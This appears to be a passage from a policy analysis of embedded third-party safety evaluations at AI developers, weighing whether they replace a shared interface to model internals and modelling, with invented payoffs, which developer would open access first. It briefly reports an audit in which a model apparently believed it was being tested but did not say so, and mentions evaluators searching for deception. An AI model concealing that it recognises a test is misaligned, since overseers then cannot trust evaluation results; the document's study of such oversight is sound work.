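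Only Goodfire's project clearly involves model internals. The other three teams will read outputs, reasoning, training records and code, and will run tests on models and checkpoints. An interface that returned activations could not replace most of this work, because it would not show what a model was rewarded for or why a manager approved a release. Safety documents, in turn, are of little use to a researcher who wants to patch activations. Embedded evaluation and an internals interface therefore overlap less than the phrase "deep access" suggests, and a developer can offer much of one without any of the other.

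### Whether the terms match the pledge

Critics say OpenAI gave assessors less access than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's phrase about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise".

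Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and gives them very different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Transluce, which has an interest in the program's success, also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

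OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns so the industry can develop good practice. It also pointed out that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The reply explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of a promise that was clear without a standard. The field also has a relevant standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its working conditions, although it doesn't prescribe a particular form of embedded work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a middle position that fits the evidence better than either side's. He welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. He concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but thinks it may well satisfy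 the weaker White House Accord.

### Goodfire's platform on OpenAI's models

Goodfire's project with OpenAI is the closest anyone has come to a shared interface to model internals, since an outside firm's interpretability software will run on a closed developer's models. Goodfire will send researchers to OpenAI, where they will use the firm's platform to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behavior and improve alignment. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the focus as "model forensics", which means analyzing a model's internal computations to catch problems that ordinary monitoring might miss.

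Goodfire's work will provide some of the experience with white-box access that Charnock and colleagues found missing in January 2026, but it isn't an audit in the usual sense. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. A firm that hopes to sell its platform to AI developers would also have trouble meeting the condition researchers have set for evaluators, that they have no other significant business with the developers. Goodfire's findings may still be correct, but the public will learn less from them than from an independent report.

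The technical side matters more for an interface. Connecting Goodfire's platform to OpenAI's models presumably requires an adapter that matches the platform's terms for layers and activations to OpenAI's code, and Goodfire can't build one without OpenAI's help. Neither company appears to have published how the connection works, so it is unclear whether the platform reads activations directly or goes through OpenAI's in-house tools. If OpenAI's engineers build the whole adapter inside their own systems, little of it may be reusable elsewhere.

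OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the firm several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand what had caused OpenAI's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

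According to IT之家's account of the reporting, which relies on unnamed sources, an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership. That price was more than four times the $1.25 billion valuation at which Goodfire had raised money in February. The two companies did not agree on a purchase. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the firm could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

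If that report is right, Goodfire has a commercial reason to make one platform work across rival companies. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 and owns a small part of it, which evidently didn't stop OpenAI from letting Goodfire in. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, other developers would have had good reason to keep Goodfire's software away from their models. As an independent supplier, Goodfire could use the same layer names and experiment formats at each company. Its position also affects which developer would have to move first.

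### The case that visits replace an interface

An evaluator embedded at a developer can use the same tools as its employees. The developer then doesn't need to build a server for outsiders, limit the data that leaves that server, or agree with its rivals on names for layers. It can screen the evaluators, give them company laptops and keep the activations on its own machines. For a few dozen evaluators a year, this almost certainly costs less than a secure public service.

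This arrangement also suits the developer politically. OpenAI signed its agreements under pressure, and around the same time California sued it over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as showing a "loss of control". A company with four respected assessors on its premises can answer accusations of secrecy without exposing activations to anyone but Goodfire. University researchers, who would benefit most from a remote service, still get no access, and they have much less influence over developers than a court or a president does.

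A developer that kept the September pledge in full might further weaken the demand for a shared interface. In its October proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. Evaluators with that access would learn the company's own system and have less need to bring their own tools. Evaluators with narrower access have more reason to want a standard service, because they can't ask the company's engineers what a variable means.

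Learning unfamiliar tools also takes up a smaller share of a long visit. If a team needs five days to learn a developer's software, that uses all of a one-week evaluation, a sixth of Transluce's six weeks and about 6 percent of Apollo's four months. Embedded evaluation is also meant to make hurried pre-release tests less important.

### The case that visits create one

The opposite argument is that evaluators who work with several companies will want a shared interface so that they don't have to rewrite their tests for each one. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and Accenture plans to work with other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture says Faculty already tests models for some of the leading AI companies.

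METR has shown that an evaluator can get similar access from several developers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all, and it intends to repeat the exercise. The companies agreed on what to provide but not on a format for requests, so each could have provided it in a different way.

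Common tools would also make it easier to compare models from different companies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalize evaluation results beyond the specific settings of the test. If one team finds signs of deception at OpenAI with one tool and another finds none at Anthropic with a different tool, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tools.

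A shared interface would save little work at first, however. If four evaluators each worked at the same three developers, it would reduce the number of connections from 12 to 7, but at a single developer it would raise the number from 4 to 5. Only Goodfire's project clearly involves internals. Even if Goodfire worked at three companies, it would need three connections without a shared interface and four with one. The saving would begin when a second interpretability firm worked at the same three companies, which would take six connections without a shared interface and five with one.

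Goodfire's own format could become the common one without any agreement, as OpenAI's chat format did. One private firm would then control the standard, and it might be used only inside the AI developers' companies. Outside researchers could use it only if Goodfire published the format and a developer opened a server for it.

Common tools for transcripts may well come sooner than a shared interface to model internals. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote afterwards that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or hard to understand. Transluce makes a product called Docent for analyzing the behavior of AI agents, and its agreement lets it use some of its own tools at OpenAI. A shared transcript format would help all four assessors without revealing anything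 about a model's architecture. It would also meet much of the evaluators' need for common tools, but it would not bring a shared internals interface any closer.

For internals, the case that evaluators inside the companies will replace a shared interface is stronger at present. Demand for identical tools depends on several interpretability teams working at several closed developers, and the agreements announced so far include one team at one developer.

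### Evidence that could settle it

A second closed developer's agreement with Goodfire would be the most useful evidence of whether visits to companies are spreading a common interface. They would be if Goodfire could start work there within days, with most of its software unchanged, but not if it had to rebuild its platform around each company's code. Independent evaluators would provide a similar test if they asked to bring the same interpretability library to each company and the companies agreed.

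The first reports from OpenAI will also help. Transluce has promised to publish which additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Transluce or Apollo asks for activations, doesn't get them, and has to leave questions open as a result, that would show demand that embedding hasn't met. If neither asks, we can infer less about demand, because both chose projects that rely on other evidence. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, which might give it more reason to ask.

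Another sign to watch is whether evaluators keep any access between visits. If a developer lets an evaluator continue running approved experiments from outside after a visit ends, instead of closing every account on the last day, it has begun to offer an interface, even if that interface has only one user.

The confidentiality rules may matter as much as the technology. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If the bar applied only to individuals, an evaluation firm could send different people to each company with the same software. If it applied to whole firms, each firm could work at only one company at a time and would have less to gain from common tools.

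The number of embedded evaluators and the billions that companies spend on them would grow whether visits were making a shared interface unnecessary or a market for shared tools was in its early stages. Neither figure can therefore be used to tell which is happening.

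## Which developer would have to move first

A developer that opened its models' internals to outsiders would immediately have to pay for the server and take on the risk of theft. Much of the benefit might come only after a rival did the same, when one set of tools would work on both companies' models. Whether a rival would follow depends on how large that later benefit is.

### A game with two developers

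Suppose two developers each decide whether to offer the interface. In this illustration, with invented numbers, offering it costs 5. A developer that offers it alone gets a benefit of 1 and so loses 4, and one that stays out gets 0. The outcome depends on how much each developer benefits when both offer it:

| Benefit to each if both offer | Net result if both offer | Net result of offering alone |
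|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

With a joint benefit of 7, both developers would gain if both offered the interface, yet both may stay out. A developer that offers it gains 2 if its rival does too and loses 4 if its rival does not. If it thinks its rival will offer the interface with probability p, its expected gain is 2p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Two developers who each put the chance at 60 percent would therefore both stay out, which is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

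One developer can solve this problem by credibly committing first. The other then gets 2 by following and 0 by staying out, so it follows. An agreement also works, and a cautious developer could avoid the risk of ending up alone by promising to open its interface on a certain date if its rival does the same.

With a joint benefit of 4, neither a first move nor an agreement would get both developers to take part. The rival would lose 1 by following, so it stays out and the first mover loses 4. Only payment or a mandate changes the outcome. A sponsor would have to pay each developer more than 1, on condition that both take part. A fine for staying out would have to exceed 1 to make a developer follow its rival, and 4 to make it offer the interface regardless of what its rival did. Forcing both to take part is worthwhile only if outsiders gain more than the 2 that the developers together lose.

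The example leaves out free-riding on what researchers learn from a rival's model. Suppose those lessons are worth 3 to a developer that stays out. Even with a joint benefit of 7, that developer would get only 2 by following, so it would prefer to stay out. The two developers would then need an enforceable agreement.

### Which numbers are more realistic

The absence of a shared interface doesn't show whether developers would jointly gain more from one than they would lose, because either way each may wait for another to move first. When Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Altman matched him the same day, so at least one first move on the related question of outside access has drawn a follower. But a pledge requires little immediate action, and OpenAI's later terms were narrower than its promise.

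Closed developers have also had plenty of chances to agree on an interface. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards and industry bodies that the company takes part in. One is the Appia Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that OpenAI helped found, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. None of the work on the list explicitly concerns access to model internals. If developers expected to gain from a joint interface, one of them could easily propose it in these bodies. The absence of such work is only weak evidence that they expect a loss, since they may not have considered the idea.

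This and the lack of proven commercial demand make the lower benefit more likely for an interface that returns raw activations and gradients. A narrower interface might be worth offering. Suppose a server that lets researchers add stored directions, but returns only token probabilities, costs 2 instead of 5. If both developers offer it and each gets a benefit of 3, each has a net gain of 1. The benefit is smaller than before, but if one developer moved first, the other might now follow. The first developer may therefore have to start by offering much less than researchers want.

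### What made earlier first moves count

OpenAI's chat format spread because many customers had already written software for it. ONNX and MCP started with fewer users, but both came with working code that others could try immediately.

Followers also risked little, because neither chat completions nor MCP required them to expose their models. A closed developer that followed another in offering access to internals would have to expose its model, even if the first mover published its server code. If the first mover's service ran for two years without a serious leak, however, rivals would have some evidence about the probability of theft.

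A credible promise not to control the standard seems to have mattered least. OpenAI made no such promise for chat completions, and rivals adopted MCP while Anthropic still controlled it. The promise would probably matter more for an interface to model internals. Whoever controlled the specification could add an operation that a rival considered unsafe, then advertise that the rival didn't support it.

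### Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of the most useful code, though for other companies' models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that draws attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model took to reach an output. Users can also change the strength of a feature and see how the output changes. The published examples use Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs also depend on transcoders from a Google project. Transcoders are small networks that imitate part of a model's computation in a more readable form.

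A year later, Anthropic followed the same pattern with a more ambitious method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct it from that description alone. A better reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation, but a human reader may still misunderstand the description.

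Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Outsiders received the training code and finished versions for popular open models. They can't run either on Claude, because the method needs Claude's activations, which they don't have access to.

Anthropic has gone further with invited evaluators. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get this access for safety reviews. According to IT之家, Anthropic's stake in Goodfire was its first direct investment in another start-up.

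Among the closed developers, Anthropic therefore does well on working code. It can also make the most credible promise about control, because it has already given MCP to a foundation, though one of its engineers still has a veto there. It does less well on customers. Many companies pay for Claude, but they haven't built software around its internals, and Anthropic hasn't given them a way to.

### OpenAI

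OpenAI has the strongest record of getting others to copy its interfaces, and it was publishing interpretability tools before this debate became prominent. In March 2024 it released Transformer Debugger, which let users switch off individual neurons during a run and see what changed, without writing any code (InfoQ, 2024). In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presented models trained to compute in simpler, more traceable steps. OpenAI designed these models to be easier to study, so they are no substitute for access to its commercial models.

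OpenAI also has open-weight models on which it could test an interface in public. *Introducing gpt-oss* announced two, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI could run a server for one of them and let anyone compare the results with those from a downloaded copy. If the results matched and OpenAI then ran the same server code on a closed model, outsiders would have more reason to trust the code, though they still couldn't check the closed model's results directly.

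OpenAI has also made the clearest public arrangement of any closed developer for outsiders to work on internals, through Goodfire. Access is by invitation, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. The arrangement could produce working code without a service that anyone else can call.

OpenAI has a mixed record on giving up control of interface standards. It kept control of chat completions but later gave AGENTS.md to a foundation and helped start Open Responses. Rivals might believe a promise not to control the shared interface if OpenAI put the specification under outside control before they had to build anything.

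### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind says its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is the largest release of interpretability tools. It covers every size of the open-weight Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools are transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Google DeepMind trained them for every layer, including in the chat-tuned versions of Gemma. In one demonstration, turning up a set of pirate features made the model praise plunder when asked about its preferences.

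The project required storing about 110 petabytes of data, and the tools have more than a trillion parameters in total. If a shared interface required every developer to supply something similar, few would do so, because dictionaries trained for one model don't fit the next. An interface that only read and changed activations would take far fewer resources to provide, and researchers could train their own dictionaries on the activations it returned. But the developer would then have to release activations in bulk, which is riskier.

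According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders by the time it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of these tools. A standard written around sparse autoencoders could therefore become dated quickly, even if the tools remain useful.

Like OpenAI, Google could test a server on an open-weight model before running it on its closed model, Gemini. It also has many customers through its cloud business. Its record on outside access to closed models is thinner. Google signed the White House Accord, but Anthropic and OpenAI made the more specific pledges in September. By these criteria, Google looks better suited to supply a design than to be the first to open a closed model.

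### Developers of open-weight models

Outsiders can already study the open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Supporting a shared interface for these models would expose nothing new, so the cost of 5 in the example falls close to zero.

Alibaba has also published its own tools. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) contains 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for 7 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. An autoencoder rewrites them as a combination of the 50 or 100 most active features from a dictionary of 65,536.

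In one example from the paper, a Qwen3 model received a prompt in English but mixed Chinese into its answer. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were and found one associated with Chinese. When they suppressed it during a new run, the Chinese text disappeared. The calculation was the same as in the Eiffel Tower example, h + αv, with the feature's direction as v and a negative α.

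*Qwen-Scope* describes such features as "practical interfaces for model development". They aren't a shared API, because feature 6159 at one layer of one model doesn't correspond to feature 6159 in any other. A closed developer could still use the idea by publishing a list of numbered features with descriptions and letting researchers turn them up or down, while keeping the directions secret. Researchers could test a description by watching the output, but they couldn't look for features that the developer had left off the list.

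Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have already served as test models for Anthropic's library, and much of the research on reasoning in early 2025 used Chinese models. Open-weight developers can therefore influence which names and layer conventions researchers learn. If Alibaba or Meta moved first, it would help settle the format, but a rival with closed models would learn little about its own risk.

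### Whether any frontier developer has to lead

A research facility, a hosting company or an interpretability vendor could instead set the convention on open-weight models without a frontier developer's permission, and closed developers could follow later. NDIF has a working research service, hosting companies have customers, and Goodfire has a commercial reason to use one platform everywhere.

Neuronpedia shows how far such cooperation has already gone. It hosts Anthropic's attribution graphs and a demonstration of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, and has added a viewer for OpenAI's easily traced models and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. The site is open source, and its circuit-tracing service has an API. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the research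 group EleutherAI and Decode Research, which works on Neuronpedia. Rivals can evidently collaborate on interpretability when the models under study are open.

A common website is not yet a common request format. Visitors can browse the Qwen-Scope features on Neuronpedia but can't run the model there. Hosting a large model costs money, which gives NDIF and commercial hosting companies an advantage.

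The history of llama.cpp, the program for running models on ordinary computers, better shows how an outside convention could spread. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes model developers who adapted to this shared program instead of building their own. IBM has a contributor working on llama.cpp support for its Granite models, and Liquid AI recommends the program in its release materials. A developer of open-weight models could likewise release each new model with an adapter for a common internals interface, so that researchers could start work the same day.

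IBM and Liquid AI had an obvious reason to do this, since more people can use a model that runs in popular software. A closed developer sells access through its own servers and doesn't need outside tools to run its model. If it had already decided to open its internals, it might adopt an established format because the tools and users would already exist, but the format alone wouldn't give it a reason to open them. Outsiders can therefore settle the interface's design, but a closed developer still has to be the first to expose a model through it.

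### The argument that openness would pay

The most direct attempt to give a commercial reason is *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), which four researchers sent to the US government in March 2025. They argue that the most valuable knowledge in AI systems will be knowledge that humans don't yet have, and that companies will need interpretability to extract it. As an early example, they mention chess concepts that researchers extracted from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

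They expect this work to take years and to need many independent firms. Those firms won't invest much while they are unsure of access to the leading models. Bau and colleagues compare closed AI developers to AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people but lost its dominance to companies that organized the open web. They saw the same shift beginning in AI, because researchers were studying the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 while OpenAI's reasoning models remained closed.

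They proposed a technical standard modeled on NDIF and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a working group for it. They also wanted public funding and computing resources. In the two-developer example, their argument implies a joint benefit closer to 7, because access to one model isn't enough to support a new industry but uniform access to many might be.

The AOL comparison is better evidence that tools built on open systems can be valuable than that the owner of a closed system gains by opening it. Google and Amazon built large businesses on an open web without having to open their own internal systems. Bau and colleagues were also mainly concerned with American competitiveness. The country could gain from an interpretability industry while the developer that made it possible lost money, in which case the developer would have to be paid or required to give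 access to its models' internals.

OpenAI has since reportedly shown interest in buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which suggests that interpretability has considerable commercial value. However, OpenAI could get some of that value by giving Goodfire access to its models, without offering a service to everyone else. The release of gpt-oss has also given researchers an American reasoning model to study, which weakens the claim that closed American models push researchers toward Chinese ones.

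The letter's writers had an interest in the outcome. Bau directs NDIF, Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce. Their experience makes them credible on whether the technology works, but less so on whether it would be profitable for a closed developer. The letter includes no estimate of revenue or cost.

### An answer for each route

No source says directly who would have to move first, so the answers below are inferences from the payoffs, the three earlier conventions and the developers' records.

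If the interface comes from the market, an outside vendor or hosting company would probably establish the format on open-weight models. OpenAI would then be the closed developer most likely to adopt it first. It has agreed to let Goodfire's platform work on its models, so it would have less left to build than its rivals. It could also test a public service on gpt-oss. It would still need to expect enough paying customers to justify the cost and risk, and nobody has yet shown that there would be enough.

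A consortium would require at least two closed developers to commit together. Anthropic looks best placed to propose one, because of its published tools and its experience with MCP, and OpenAI or Google could be the second member. The members would have the best chance with a narrow interface that returns token probabilities and keeps activations on the developer's servers. If they proposed full access from the start, they would probably produce more agreements on terms but no server.

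Under regulation, no developer has to volunteer. Who moves first would still matter if the European Commission asked one developer for access through a detailed set of operations before asking the others. That developer's server would be the only working example when the Commission wrote its next request. A company that expects a mandate therefore has a reason to publish a design early, even if it would prefer not to have an interface.
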